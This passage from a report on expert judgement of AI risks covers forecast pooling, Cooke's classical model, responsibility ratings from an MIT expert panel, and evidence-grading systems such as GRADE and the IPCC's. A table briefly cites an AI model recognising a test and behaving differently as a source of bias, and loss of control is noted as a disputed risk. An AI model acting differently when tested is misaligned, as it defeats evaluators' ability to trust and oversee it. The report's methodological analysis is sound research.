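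Some forecasters also push the pooled number away from 50%, which they call extremizing. Two experts might start from even odds and then see different pieces of evidence, each of which justifies 70%. Every averaging rule returns 70%, but each piece multiplies the odds by 7/3, so a person who had seen both would have odds of 49 to 9, or 84%. In *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity*, Satopää and colleagues (2015) modelled forecasters who hold different information and proved that a small push towards the extremes is more likely to improve a pooled forecast than to worsen it.

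The usual method is to raise the pooled odds to a power greater than 1. With a power of 1.5, the 1.6% in the example becomes 0.2%. For elections or wars, researchers can choose the power by testing it on past forecasts, but there are no past AI catastrophes to test it on. The correction is also unjustified if the experts have all read the same papers, because they have no separate evidence to combine.

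### Cooke's classical model

All these rules treat the experts alike. Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed the "classical model" to give more weight to experts who have shown that they can judge their own uncertainty. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, set out how it works:

1. The analysts write seed questions, which come from the experts' own field and have answers that the analysts know, or soon will, but the experts don't. For instance, a panel meeting in November 2019 could estimate the share of children in Europe without vaccinations in recent years, a month before the World Health Organization published the figures. Cooke originally recommended eight to ten seed questions. Hanea and Nane want at least 15.
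2. For each seed question and each question of real interest, every expert gives three values: a low one that the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, a median, and a high one that it has a 5% chance of exceeding. The true answers should then fall into the four resulting intervals 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time.
3. The calibration score measures how well the seed answers fit this pattern. If there are M seed questions and a share sₖ of the answers falls into interval k, which should hold a share pₖ, the analysts calculate 2M × Σ sₖ ln(sₖ / pₖ). They then use a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom to find the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by luck. That probability is the score.
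4. The information score rewards narrow ranges, since an expert could be well calibrated by always giving very wide ones. It is Σ pₖ ln(pₖ / uₖ), where uₖ is the part of the whole scale that interval k covers. On a scale from 0 to 100, an expert who answers 5, 50 and 95 scores zero, and one who answers 5, 15 and 25 scores 1.2.
5. Each expert's weight is the product of the two scores. Experts below a calibration cutoff get no weight, and the analysts choose the cutoff that makes the combined answer score best on the seed questions. The final result is the weighted mean of the experts' probability distributions.

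With ten seed questions, the highest possible calibration score is 0.83. An expert gets this score when one correct answer falls below the expert's range for that question, one falls above it, and the other eight fall inside, four on each side of the median. An expert whose ranges contain all ten correct answers scores about 0.001 if every answer is below the median, because the medians were consistently too high.

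Most experts do poorly on this test. Hanea and Nane report that 73% of 322 experts in studies before 2006 scored below 0.05, the conventional threshold for rejecting the hypothesis that an expert is well calibrated. *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts* (Colson and Cooke, 2018) reports that fewer than a third of the experts in 33 later studies were statistically accurate. These experts were answering questions about their own fields, so there is little reason to assume an untested panel is well calibrated.

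The score is crude when there are few seed questions. An expert whose 90% ranges miss four of ten answers, two on each side, gets about 0.10 and still passes. The score can also reward experts for missing answers on purpose. In *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, Clemen (2008) asked whether the weighting gives experts a reason to state their honest beliefs on every question. An expert whose ranges contain all ten answers, five on each side of the median, scores 0.55. Deliberately missing one answer on each side would raise this to 0.83.

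The last step, averaging distributions, is easy to get wrong. Suppose one expert gives 5, 15 and 25 for some percentage and another gives 40, 50 and 60. Averaging these values gives 22.5, 32.5 and 42.5, so the pooled range lies mostly in a gap that both experts thought very unlikely to contain the truth. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) reports that a statistical test rejected the calibration of ranges pooled this way in 18 of the 33 later studies. Averaging the distributions instead keeps both experts' ranges in the result.

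### Do the weights work on new questions?

Colson and Cooke compared performance weights with equal weights by scoring each pooled answer as its calibration multiplied by its information. Performance weights scored higher in 32 of the 33 studies, and their score was on average 3.4 times as high. But the seed questions used for scoring had also been used to set the performance weights, which gave those weights some advantage.

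Weights should be tested on questions that weren't used to set them. The questions analysts want answered are rarely suitable, because analysts turn to experts when nobody can observe the answer in time. Researchers instead set the weights with some of the seed questions and test them on the others. Clemen left out one question at a time and found that performance weights beat equal weights in only 9 of 14 studies. If the two methods were equally good, chance would produce a result at least that strong about a fifth of the time. Clemen compared equal weights to index funds, which professional stock pickers seldom beat.

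In *Response to discussants*, Cooke (2008) checked half of Clemen's numbers and found them correct, but objected to the method. Colson and Cooke illustrate the problem with a coin. One expert says it has an 80% chance of landing heads, another says 20%, and the record contains equal numbers of heads and tails. Both experts deserve the same weight, which gives a pooled chance of 50%. If one tail is left out, the first expert gets four times the weight of the second, and the pooled chance of tails drops to 32%. The pool is then scored on how well it predicted the missing tail. Leaving out a head likewise lowers the pooled chance of heads to 32%.

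Cooke instead split the seed questions of 13 studies into halves and used each half to predict the other. Performance weights did better in 20 of the 26 comparisons, though the two comparisons from each study are not really independent because they use the same experts. Lin and Cheng, again leaving out one question at a time, found a significant advantage for performance weights across 28 studies and then no significant difference across 40.

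The most extensive test, by Eggstaff and colleagues, covered 62 studies and every possible way of dividing the seed questions in two. Performance weights beat equal weights in 45 of the studies. Colson and Cooke adapted this method to their 33 later studies, setting the weights with 80% of the seed questions, testing them on the remaining 20%, and averaging over every split of that size. Performance weights did better in 26 of the 33, which would happen by chance about once in 1,000 tries. However, their average advantage fell from 3.4 times to 1.4 times, and in the worst case they scored less than half as well as equal weights. *Out-of-Sample Validation for Structured Expert Judgment of Asian Carp Establishment* reports a more typical result from a study of whether Asian carp would settle in Lake Erie. The performance weights did somewhat worse on new questions but still beat equal weights.

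The remaining advantage is in precision. On new questions, the performance-weighted answers were about twice as informative as the equally weighted ones, but their calibration score was only about three quarters as high. That trade-off may suit an engineer who needs a usable estimate. It is less attractive for AI catastrophes, where understating the uncertainty could do more harm than giving a wide range.

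### The IDEA protocol

Analysts can also try to improve the answers before combining them. The IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") is a relative of Delphi that lets the experts talk. Hemming's *The IDEA Protocol and performance weighting for expert elicitation* describes a version in which a varied group of experts study the problem separately and give private first estimates. They see how the estimates compare, discuss them with a facilitator, and then make second estimates anonymously, which the analysts combine mathematically. The discussion is meant to bring out reasons and clear up misunderstandings, and the experts don't have to agree at the end.

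Hanea, McBride and colleagues (2017), in *Investigate Discuss Estimate Aggregate for structured expert judgement*, tested the IDEA protocol on geopolitical events and found that it did well against an equally weighted average and a prediction market. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* describes a remote version in which 76 people in eight groups forecast 14 events on the Great Barrier Reef. The organisers could later check those forecasts against what happened, which a panel on AI risks can't do for most of the outcomes that matter to it.

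### Why weighting is hard for AI risks

Hanea and Nane argue that seed questions should have exactly the same format as the questions of interest, because there is no reason to expect skill at one task to carry over to another. They cite two studies in which experts who were better at estimating single quantities tended to be worse at estimating how quantities depend on one another. An AI panel could easily find seed questions, such as next quarter's sales of AI chips or the number of AI-related fraud cases that police will record this year, but skill at predicting these may not indicate how well an expert understands engineered pandemics.

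The classical model is also designed for continuous quantities, such as a percentage or a sum of money, whereas "Will AI cause more than a million deaths by 2030?" has a yes-or-no answer. Cooke proposed a version for such questions, but analysts have seldom used it, and it needs many more seed questions. If an expert correctly gives a 1% chance to each of 20 unrelated events, there is an 82% chance that none of them happens. If the true chance of each is 5%, there is still a 36% chance that none happens. So when none happens, 20 questions are too few to show whether the expert judges rare events well or badly underestimates them.

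Giving more weight to experts with good recent records could even make the combined estimate worse. In any period without a catastrophe, the experts who gave catastrophes the lowest probabilities score best, whether they had good reasons or just never expect anything to go wrong. Until a catastrophe happened, the weights would favour complacent experts.

Seed questions would also add considerably to participants' work. The average member of the MIT panel claimed expertise in about eight risks, so 15 seed questions for each would have added about 120 questions to an already long survey. A smaller set could still help check whether a panel's ranges are generally too narrow, even if the organisers then gave everyone equal weight. This would give readers some evidence of how well the panel judges uncertainty, which an unweighted average of untested experts does not.

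### One figure or all the answers

If no rule for combining the answers is clearly best, a research team can publish every answer in a histogram, or at least give the median and quartiles. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) does this for a 2025 panel that estimated the chance of AI solving a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. A quarter of the experts put it at 81% and another quarter at 30%. A pooled figure of about 55% would have hidden the experts' quite different views of where AI was heading.

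The case for combining experts' probabilities is that a minister or an insurer needs one number to act on. Safety rules typically compare a probability with a limit, and Saeri and colleagues cite guidelines of this kind for American dams. Weighing the cost of a precaution against the expected loss also requires a single probability to multiply by the damage. The arithmetic mean is a defensible choice for someone with no reason to trust one expert over another.

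Organisers can give decision-makers both a single figure and the spread of answers. They should choose the rule for combining answers before they see them, so that they can't pick the one that supports the conclusion they prefer, and they should also report what the other rules would have given. Often the choice of rule won't change the decision. A regulator who would act on a 0.1% risk should act on every figure in the table of ten experts, which range from 1% to 10.8%. But a regulator whose limit is 10% would act only on the mean of the second panel. That regulator has to decide how seriously to take the two experts who said 50%, and would do better to read their reasons than to rely on a formula.

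## What does it mean when experts agree on who is responsible?

The MIT panel rated seven kinds of actor and assigned most of the responsibility for addressing AI risks to developers and governance bodies. But "responsible" has several meanings, and panelists had to give a single number to cover three of them.

### How the panel rated the seven actors

MIT defines the actors by what they do. General-purpose developers create foundation models, which other products build on. Specialised developers make AI systems for one industry or task. Deployers put AI into products and services or use it inside their own organisation. Governance actors write or enforce laws, regulations and standards, and infrastructure providers supply computing power, cloud services or data. Users rely on AI systems without changing them much. Affected stakeholders, such as job applicants rejected by an employer's software,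 feel the effects of AI decisions indirectly.

For each risk, experts rated each actor from 1 (not at all responsible) to 5 (primarily responsible). General-purpose developers had medians of 4 or 5 for nearly all of the 24 risks, and governance actors had the same for most of them. Their vulnerability ratings combine an actor's exposure to AI with how much harm it would suffer if things went wrong. For four of the actors, the typical medians were:

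| Actor | Responsibility | Vulnerability |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose developers | 4 to 5 | 3 to 4 |
| Users | 3 at most | 4 to 5 |
| Affected stakeholders | 2 to 3 | 4 to 5 |
| Infrastructure providers | "comparatively low" | 2 |

Saeri and colleagues describe two of these rows inconsistently. Elsewhere in their discussion, they say infrastructure providers and users, like deployers, have moderate to high responsibility for many risks. A median of 3 would roughly fit both descriptions. "Infrastructure provider" is also an awkward category because it combines companies that rent out computing power with companies that supply data, and the team concedes that their responsibilities differ.

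MIT's public summary calls the contrast between responsibility and vulnerability a "responsibility gap". Such a gap is not necessarily a fault, since airline passengers are vulnerable to engine failure but aren't responsible for inspecting the engines. Saeri and colleagues make this point themselves, and add medicines and nuclear power as examples. They worry that AI has few mechanisms comparable to the mandatory standards, enforcement and liability that penalize carelessness by the people in charge of those industries. They may well be right, but this is an argument about law and incentives, and the panel's ratings are not evidence for or against it.

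### The knife and the platform

Some panelists rejected the majority's view. One, writing about discrimination, held users more responsible than developers of general-purpose AI, arguing that preventing misuse at the source destroys the benefits of a general-purpose tool and doesn't stop determined people. The panelist compared AI with a knife. If manufacturers took more of the blame for knife crime than the people who commit it, they would sell only blunt knives, which are no use to anyone, and the criminals would switch to clubs.

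Holding the user responsible is plausible when someone sets out to make a chatbot produce racist abuse. It is less plausible for much of the discrimination that AI causes, because an employer who screens applicants with a biased system may not know that it is biased. A company that runs a model on its own servers can also refuse some requests, whereas a knife maker loses control of the knife once a customer buys it. Saeri and colleagues argue that, for the most severe harms, users and deployers would act too late or on too small a scale.

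Another panelist preferred a comparison with social media, where individuals share false information but the platforms are the best place to stop it. The two panelists could agree on most facts about AI and still disagree about how much usefulness is worth giving up for safety, and about whether a user's decision to do harm takes responsibility away from the supplier of the tool.

### Three questions in one score

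The score combines how far an actor should take the lead (obligation), how far it has the specialised skills and resources needed (capability) and how far it causes or contributes to the harm (causal influence). Experts did not rate these parts separately, which Saeri and colleagues list as a limitation of the study.

Suppose two experts rate a regulator's responsibility for AI-assisted fraud. Each privately scores the three parts and takes the average:

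| | Obligation | Capability | Causal influence | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 5 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Expert B | 3 | 5 | 4 | 4 |

Two experts, A and B, may both rate a regulator "highly responsible" and so appear to agree. But A thinks the regulator has a clear duty and too few skilled staff, and would presumably want to give it more money. B thinks the regulator already has all the staff it needs and that someone else should take the lead, so B would consider the extra money a waste.

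Conversely, experts can have the same view of an actor and still give ratings that are far apart. Suppose three experts all privately give the regulator 5 for obligation, 2 for capability and 2 for causal influence. One averages these scores and answers 3. Another thinks only duty matters and answers 5. The third thinks nobody can be responsible for more than they are able to do, and answers 2.

In *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) give some support to the third expert. They argue that a duty should be achievable with the capabilities and support an actor has. For example, they consider it unrealistic to expect a person to take over a self-driving vehicle instantly. If so, low capability should limit an actor's obligation, but averaging the two lets a high obligation make up for low capability.

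The panelists' comments show that they reasoned from different parts of the definition. One rated the makers of specialised biology models as primarily responsible for dangerous capabilities because those makers are uniquely able to reduce the danger. Another gave developers the top rating because their design choices shape what a system produces. A third, writing about unemployment, argued that makers of solar cells are not responsible for coal miners who lose their jobs, and that call centres, not chatbot makers, should look after the staff whom chatbots displace. On this view, a developer can contribute to a harm without being obliged to address it.

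Even causal influence is ambiguous. Saeri and colleagues describe it in one passage as allowing the harm by failing to act, and in another as causing or contributing to the harm. The difference matters little for developers but a great deal for regulators, who can fail to prevent fraud without helping anyone commit it. One panelist rated governance actors as minimally responsible for fraud and called the opposite view a category error, like saying that judges are responsible for crimes. This panelist saw a regulator's job as making others address the risk. Another panelist, discussing AI systems that work worse for some groups of people, raised governance actors to "highly responsible" because missing rules directly enable companies to deploy such systems. The two experts may still agree about what regulators actually do.

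### Hart, Vincent and the drunken captain

For their definition, Saeri and colleagues cite the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart and the philosopher Nicole Vincent. Hart separated four senses of "responsible" with a story about a ship's captain, which Karin Boxer quotes and analyses in Pulman's *Hart on Responsibility*:

- The captain is responsible for the safety of everyone aboard, because that is part of the job (role-responsibility).
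- The captain gets drunk every night and is responsible for the loss of the ship, though he blames the winter storms (causal responsibility, which even weather can have).
- Doctors consider him sane and therefore responsible for his actions (capacity-responsibility).
- The courts find him responsible for the deaths, and he is morally to blame for them as well (liability-responsibility).

Obligation in the MIT study is close to Hart's role-responsibility, and causal influence is close to his causal responsibility. Capability is different from his capacity-responsibility, which, as Porter and colleagues explain, refers to psychological capacities such as understanding and self-control, not technical skills and budgets.

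The study's definition of responsibility does not include liability. This is easy to miss because Saeri and colleagues write that the ratings fit product-liability law, and the heading of MIT's *Responsibility*, a web page with the results, is a question about who "should bear responsibility", which some readers will take to mean who should pay. An expert can think that developers should lead the work against fraud without thinking that they should compensate every victim.

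Vincent's *A Structured Taxonomy of Responsibility Concepts* (2011) distinguishes six senses of responsibility and explains how they depend on one another. Most harms have many causes, so contributing to a harm isn't enough to single someone out. People usually look for a contributor who also had a duty, and a person's duties depend partly on what they are able to do. Liability comes after questions of causation, duty and ability.

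Vincent offers the taxonomy as a way to find the source of a dispute and resolve it. If two experts disagree about whether a cloud company could detect a fraudster among its customers, an engineer may be able to settle the matter. If they agree that it could, but only by reading everyone's data, and disagree about whether it should, their dispute is about obligation, which an engineer can't settle. A questionnaire with separate questions for capability, causal influence and obligation would show how much of a panel's disagreement concerns each.

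### When several actors are primarily responsible

The experts divided 100 points when they judged severity, but they rated each actor's responsibility separately, so they could call several actors "primarily responsible" for the same risk. Two experts might both give developers a 5 and regulators a 4, even if one thinks developers should do four fifths of the work and the other thinks developers and regulators should share it equally.

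Experts can reasonably give several actors high responsibility ratings if the ratings describe causes. Porter and colleagues suggest a test from legal theory, under which something is a cause if it is a necessary part of a set of conditions sufficient for the harm. For example, a fraudster might empty a bank account with a cloned voice after a developer released the voice model without safeguards, a deployer sold access to it without checking its customers, and the bank accepted a voice as proof of identity. If the fraud needed all three failures, each was a cause, but this doesn't determine what percentage of the responsibility each actor bears.

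Such ratings are of little use for dividing up the work. They don't show who must test the voice model, who pays for the test or who can stop the sale, and each company may assume that another will catch the fraudster. Saeri and colleagues worry about an "accountability sink", in which many actors share responsibility and none ends up holding it. They also see a possible benefit, because several layers of protection are safer than one. The outcome probably depends on whether each actor has a definite task.

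Saeri and colleagues would leave primary responsibility with developers of general-purpose AI and governance actors, and treat everyone else's efforts as additional protection. But they fear that both groups' efforts could weaken at the same time. A developer that takes precautions may fall behind its competitors, which gives it a reason to press governments for weaker rules. They acknowledge that their data can't show how best to hold each actor accountable.

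The seven categories also describe activities rather than companies. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic both develop and deploy general-purpose AI, and one panelist suspected that this confused the others. This panelist argued that such companies can do something about misinformation as deployers, for example by limiting vulnerable people's access to a chatbot, but much less as developers. Another panelist made a similar argument about privacy, since the deployer decides what data to collect and how long to keep them. Some panelists who agreed about "developers" may therefore have been thinking of a few famous companies. Legislators need to separate the two roles, because a duty on whoever builds a model and a duty on whoever offers it to the public can fall on different firms.

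### The earlier panel that did not agree

An earlier Delphi study came closer to asking who should do what. Between October 2019 and October 2020, Stahl, Brooks and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring ethics and human rights in artificial intelligence*, asked experts which ethical and human rights problems of AI were most pressing and which measures should come first. They drew up a list of 1,200 experts and approached 231 of them, mostly Europeans. The study had three rounds:

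| Round | Task | Usable responses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Answer five open questions about problems and remedies | 41 |
| 2 | Rate the problems and 52 possible measures from 1 to 5 | 26 |
| 3 | Choose three of the 15 best-rated measures, and explain how and by whom each should be implemented | 43 |

Stahl and colleagues had hoped for a consensus and were surprised not to find one. The most popular measure, better methods for testing AI systems, received only 16 votes. Suggestions for who should implement it included "global experts", "Europe", "industries" and an "AI coalition". Stahl and colleagues report that even when a measure was clearly defined, the experts did not agree on who was responsible for it. In the first round, respondents had already criticised existing measures for unclear roles and for the risk of shifting the burden onto developers or consumers.

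Stahl and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that "AI" may cover too many different technologies for anyone to match problems with solutions. The second is that the problems, the solutions and the people involved depend on one another. For example, a law may rely on a technical standard to define liability, and the programmer who helps write that standard may also work for an AI company and belong to a privacy group. They conclude that it would be better to ask how to shape the whole system of organisations around AI than to look for one measure and one responsible party for each problem.

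The study's design may explain the lack of consensus more simply. Each round set a different task, so the experts saw summaries of earlier answers but could never revise their own. At least 17 of the 43 people in the last round had not given a usable response in the one before. The university's ethics committee had allowed only anonymous data, so the team couldn't follow individuals from round to round. The lack of consensus is therefore weak evidence that the experts' differences couldn't be reconciled.

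The team was also surprised that no legislation made the top 15. It had ranked the measures by the average of their desirability, feasibility and probability, which, like the MIT responsibility score, combined what ought to happen with what can happen. A law scoring 5 for desirability, 3 for feasibility and 2 for probability would average 3.3, and so rank below a code of conduct scoring 3, 4 and 5, which would average 4. Experts who badly wanted new laws but had little faith in parliaments would have pushed those laws down the list, and the last round offered only the top 15.

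Still, the comparison should make readers cautious about the MIT result. It is easier to agree that developers are "highly responsible" for a risk than to agree that they should run and pay for a particular test.

### What agreement is worth on a question of values

Saeri and colleagues describe the disagreement about responsibility as largely normative, meaning that it concerns what people ought to do. Their example is whether infrastructure providers should be responsible when many AI agents interact and cause harm. The answer depends on how much weight to give remote causes and on where in the supply chain liability should lie, and more data would not settle either point. They consider vulnerability, by contrast, largely factual. MIT's *Vulnerability* likewise explains that vulnerability ratings concern who is likely to be affected, "not who should act".

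The contrast isn't sharp, because disagreements about vulnerability can be about definitions, and disagreements about responsibility often include factual claims. One panelist agreed that users suffer when attackers exploit an AI system, but rated users as less vulnerable because only developers and deployers are exposed to the attack itself. On responsibility, one panelist thought infrastructure providers couldn't be responsible for discrimination unless society gave up on privacy, while another pointed out that these providers decide which tools for detecting bias are available and at what price. An engineer could check much of what these two panelists said.

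The ratings can defensibly be used as evidence about causes and capabilities. Philosophers distinguish between "impure" moral deference, where people accept someone's moral conclusion because that person knows more of the relevant facts, and "pure" deference, where they accept the moral judgement itself. The philosopher Sarah McGrath discusses the distinction in the podcast episode *Are there moral experts*. A legislator who puts a duty on developers because the panel knows what safety filters can do is deferring only in the impure sense, much like someone who trusts an engineer about a bridge. But each score combines the panel's knowledge of filters with its opinions about duty, so the written comments are a better source for this purpose than the medians.

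The ratings can also show professional norms, meaning what people who work on AI risk expect of a careful developer or regulator. This could matter in court. As Porter and colleagues note, negligence means falling short of the standard of a reasonable person carrying out the same function, and the views of people in the field may help establish what is reasonable. But most of the panelists worked in research, and few worked for the frontier companies or governments to which they assigned so much of the work, so the norms they expressed apply mostly to other people.

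A more sceptical view is that experts have no special authority over the public on questions of duty. Archard (2011), in *Why moral philosophers are not and should not be moral experts*, reaches a similar conclusion about philosophers. Archard argues that moral theories ultimately rest on common-sense morality, which ordinary people already know how to use, and rejects the usual arguments that philosophers disagree too much to be experts and that nobody could identify the experts among them. Even if philosophers have some limited expertise, the values of autonomy and democracy count against deferring to it. AI specialists have a weaker claim to moral expertise than philosophers, since Saeri and colleagues selected them for their work on AI risk and not for training in ethics.

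Some philosophers do defend moral expertise, and Lohmar cites Peter Singer's 1972 defence as a prominent example. Singer argued that people who are trained in moral reasoning, and have time to gather the facts and think about them, are more likely than others to reach sound conclusions. Some of the panelists have spent years thinking about what AI companies owe the public, and they have probably learned something from it.

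Deferring to experts seems normal in most subjects but suspicious in morality. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* explains the difference by comparing moral deference to deferring to a peer, someone no better placed to judge than oneself, which would be suspicious in any subject. One peer's opinion is seldom a good reason to abandon one's own, but hundreds of peers independently reaching the same opinion would still be a reason to reconsider. The MIT panelists come from similar professions and saw one another's ratings before giving their final ones, so their agreement carries less weight than their number suggests.

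Of these views, the one that treats agreement as evidence about causes and capabilities relies most on the panelists' knowledge and least on their moral authority. If they agree that a developer can block a certain kind of request and that a cloud company can't see it, a legislator has good reason to believe them. But the people rated most vulnerable should have a say in who must then act and at whose expense, and the study didn't survey the general public. Asking a sample of the public the same question about obligation would show whether the experts' idea of a developer's duty is widely shared or peculiar to their field.

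## How do panels rate the quality of the evidence for a risk?

A legislator who relies on a panel for facts also needs to know what the experts based their answers on. Ten specialists may agree because each ran an experiment and got the same result, or because all ten read the same unchecked report, and their ratings would look the same either way. Climate science and medicine have formal systems for grading the evidence behind a claim. The best-known assessments of AI risk describe evidence quality much more loosely or leave it out.

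### Why agreement and evidence need separate ratings

Experts can agree on a claim that few studies support, and they can disagree about one that many people have studied. Four claims about AI show the possible combinations:

| | Strong evidence | Weak evidence |
|---|---|---|
| High agreement | AI systems can find dangerous flaws in widely used software | AI users are extremely vulnerable to power centralisation |
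| Low agreement | AI is reducing employment among young workers | People could lose control of AI systems |

The claim about software flaws is easy to check without taking an expert's word for it. According to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), an AI model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. An attacker could use the flaw to crash a machine by sending it two malformed packets of data. A programmer can send the same packets and see whether the machine crashes.

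The MIT panel met its organisers' test for consensus when it rated AI users "extremely vulnerable" to power centralisation. But most of that harm has yet to happen, so the experts had few measurements and presumably reasoned from history and economics.

The data on jobs are fairly good, but they conflict. The UN panel cites American figures showing a relative fall in employment of roughly 15% among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, and Danish figures showing almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. The panel thinks the two countries' institutions may explain the difference. Economists can accept both sets of figures and still disagree about what will happen next.

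According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), some experts consider loss of control implausible, while others think it could end in human extinction. The evidence for risks that depend on future capabilities, like this one, comes from laboratory studies, modelling and theory.

A single consensus score would put the claims about software flaws and power centralisation on the same scale. But new research could easily overturn the experts' view of power centralisation, whereas the flaw in OpenBSD existed regardless of what anyone thought.

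### How climate scientists combine the two

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the United Nations set up in 1988, reviews climate research for governments. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues set out its rating system in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report on Consistent Treatment of Uncertainties* (2010). The authors of an IPCC report take these steps for each important finding:

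1. They rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, according to its type, amount, quality and consistency.
2. They rate the agreement as low, medium or high.
3. They combine the two ratings into a level of confidence, which can be very low, low, medium, high or very high.
4. If they can also put a probability on the finding, they use a term with a fixed meaning. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90% and "virtually certain" at least 99%.

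The third step, assigning a level of confidence, has no formula. Confidence should rise with evidence and agreement, but two teams could assign different levels to the same combination without breaking any rule. Consistency also counts as part of the evidence, so a set of studies with consistent findings may raise the ratings for both evidence and agreement.

Confidence and probability are easy to confuse. Someone can be very confident that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, but have very little confidence in an estimate that some AI disaster has a 50% chance of happening. The MIT panel's percentages are probabilities, reported without a level of confidence.

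Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it. They suggest that authors write down their own judgements before any discussion, much as experts do in the first round of a Delphi study.

Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, admires the IPCC for reaching agreement through long discussion instead of voting, and for recording dissent and alternative interpretations. But the paper also cites critics who think seeking consensus favours expected, quantifiable outcomes and plays down extreme ones. This problem could be worse for AI, because AI experts disagree most about extreme risks.

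### How medicine grades evidence

Medical reviewers commonly use a system called GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation). They grade all the studies on a question together, and separately for each outcome. The same drug might have high-quality evidence that it lowers blood pressure and low-quality evidence that it prevents strokes. There are four grades:

- High: the true effect is very probably close to the estimate.
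- Moderate: the true effect is probably close to the estimate, but it could be substantially different.
- Low: the true effect may well be substantially different.
- Very low: the true effect is probably substantially different.

Randomised trials, which assign people to a treatment by chance, start at high. Observational studies, which compare people who happened to receive different treatments, start at low. Reviewers can then lower the grade for five reasons, all of which have counterparts in AI research:

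| Reason | Medical example | AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | Patients know which treatment they received | A model recognises a test and behaves differently |
| Inconsistency | Similar trials give different results | American and Danish job figures conflict |
| Indirectness | Doctors apply a trial in adults to children | Researchers test help with harmless laboratory tasks instead of weapons |
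| Imprecision | A trial has too few patients | A study of novices has too few participants |
| Publication bias | Companies publish only favourable trials | Developers choose which test results to share |

Indirectness is hard to avoid in research on biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues explain that an experiment on whether AI helps people make such weapons could break national security law or an international treaty. Researchers therefore use substitute tasks, such as culturing low-risk bacteria.

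Reviewers can also raise the grade of observational evidence if the effect is large, which usually means it at least doubles or halves the risk, or if a bigger dose has a bigger effect. They can do the same if the likely distortions in the data would have hidden the effect rather than created it.

### Do raters reach the same grade?

Mustafa and colleagues tested this in *The GRADE approach is reproducible in assessing the quality of evidence of quantitative evidence syntheses* (2013). After some training, 25 people rated the evidence for 16 outcomes, first by general impression and then with GRADE. The researchers measured reliability on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement:

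| Raters | General impression | With GRADE |
|---|---|---|
| 15 members of the GRADE working group | 0.27 | 0.72 |
| 10 students of research methods | 0.31 | 0.66 |

Reliability did not improve further when pairs of raters agreed on a joint grade.

Results were more uneven in an earlier pilot study, *Systems for grading the quality of evidence and the strength of recommendations II* (Atkins et al., 2005), in which 17 assessors judged evidence on 12 medical questions. Their agreement beyond chance ranged from 0 to 0.82, depending on the question. So even with GRADE, one person's grade shouldn't settle a dispute. But raters have to give a reason for every change of grade, so a critic can find the step they disagree with.

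If a Delphi survey on AI risks included the question "How good is the evidence, from 1 to 5?", the answers might be about as unreliable as the GRADE experts' first impressions (left-hand column of the table). Panelists would need criteria and probably some practice.

### What AI assessments do instead

Saeri and colleagues did not ask the MIT panel to rate evidence quality. Asking once per risk would have added about eight answers for the average panelist. Some of the written reasons would also have been hard to grade. One expert defended a high estimate for the scenario with mitigations by writing that cyberattacks "will be a permanent fixture" of AI risk, which may be true but doesn't refer to any study.

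The panels run by Ojanen and colleagues and by Stahl and colleagues didn't ask for evidence ratings either. Three panels are too few to show how rare such ratings are in this field.

The UN panel has 40 members and a mandate to document both scientific consensus and disagreement about AI. Its preliminary report of July 2026 represents a "broad consensus", but no member has to endorse every point. The panel doesn't say which points members rejected or how many members rejected them, so readers can't distinguish a claim that all 40 accept from one that a dozen doubt.

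The panel doesn't grade its findings. One box in the report describes a randomised experiment with nearly a thousand secondary school students in Türkiye. Those who used an ordinary chatbot did 48% better in mathematics practice but underperformed on a later test. Another box describes a 14-year-old boy who died by suicide after long conversations with a chatbot, according to his mother's testimony to Congress. Both belong in the report, but a GRADE reviewer would initially rate the experiment as high-quality evidence and treat a single case as very weak evidence about how often chatbots cause such deaths.

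The panel lists seven areas in which it "cannot yet draw confident scientific conclusions" instead of grading the evidence. They include effects on jobs, the risk that non-state groups will use AI to make biological weapons, and whether governance measures work. The list is useful, but it amounts to a scale with only two levels, and readers may assume that the panel is confident about everything left off it, such as cyberattacks.

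A report without grades is also easy to oversell. When the United Nations (2026) announced the panel's findings, its technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, said the findings on who benefits from AI were "independently verified". But the panel had reviewed existing research and called its own conclusions preliminary.

More than 100 experts contributed to the International AI Safety Report. Governments and international organisations nominated an advisory panel, but its members gave only technical feedback, and the writing team decided what to include. The report discusses the evidence gaps for each risk and marks with an asterisk sources that come from AI companies or mostly from their employees. According to Bommasani, the previous edition did not require sources to be peer reviewed and selected them for their originality, their impact and how openly they described their methods and limitations.

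In their section on cyberattacks, Bengio and colleagues call some of the evidence "strong" and consider it "very likely" that AI has contributed to the rise in phishing, in which criminals trick people into giving away passwords or money. But they don't explain there what makes evidence strong or what probability "very likely" stands for. In IPCC reports, "very likely" means a probability of at least 90%.

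### Grading one claim: AI helps cyberattackers

The claim that AI helps cyberattackers combines at least three claims, and the evidence for each is different. A reviewer who adapted GRADE might grade them like this:

| Claim | Main evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| AI can find flaws in real software | Competitions, and flaws that programmers have confirmed and fixed | High |
| Criminals and state-linked groups use AI in attacks | Companies' reports on misuse of their systems and on malware | Moderate |
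| AI has made attacks more frequent or more damaging | Rising numbers of attacks | Very low |

For the first claim, Bengio and colleagues cite a competition run by DARPA, an American defence research agency. One AI system found 77% of the flaws that the organisers had planted in real software, as well as others they had not planted. The organisers knew which flaws they had planted, so there is little room for bias.

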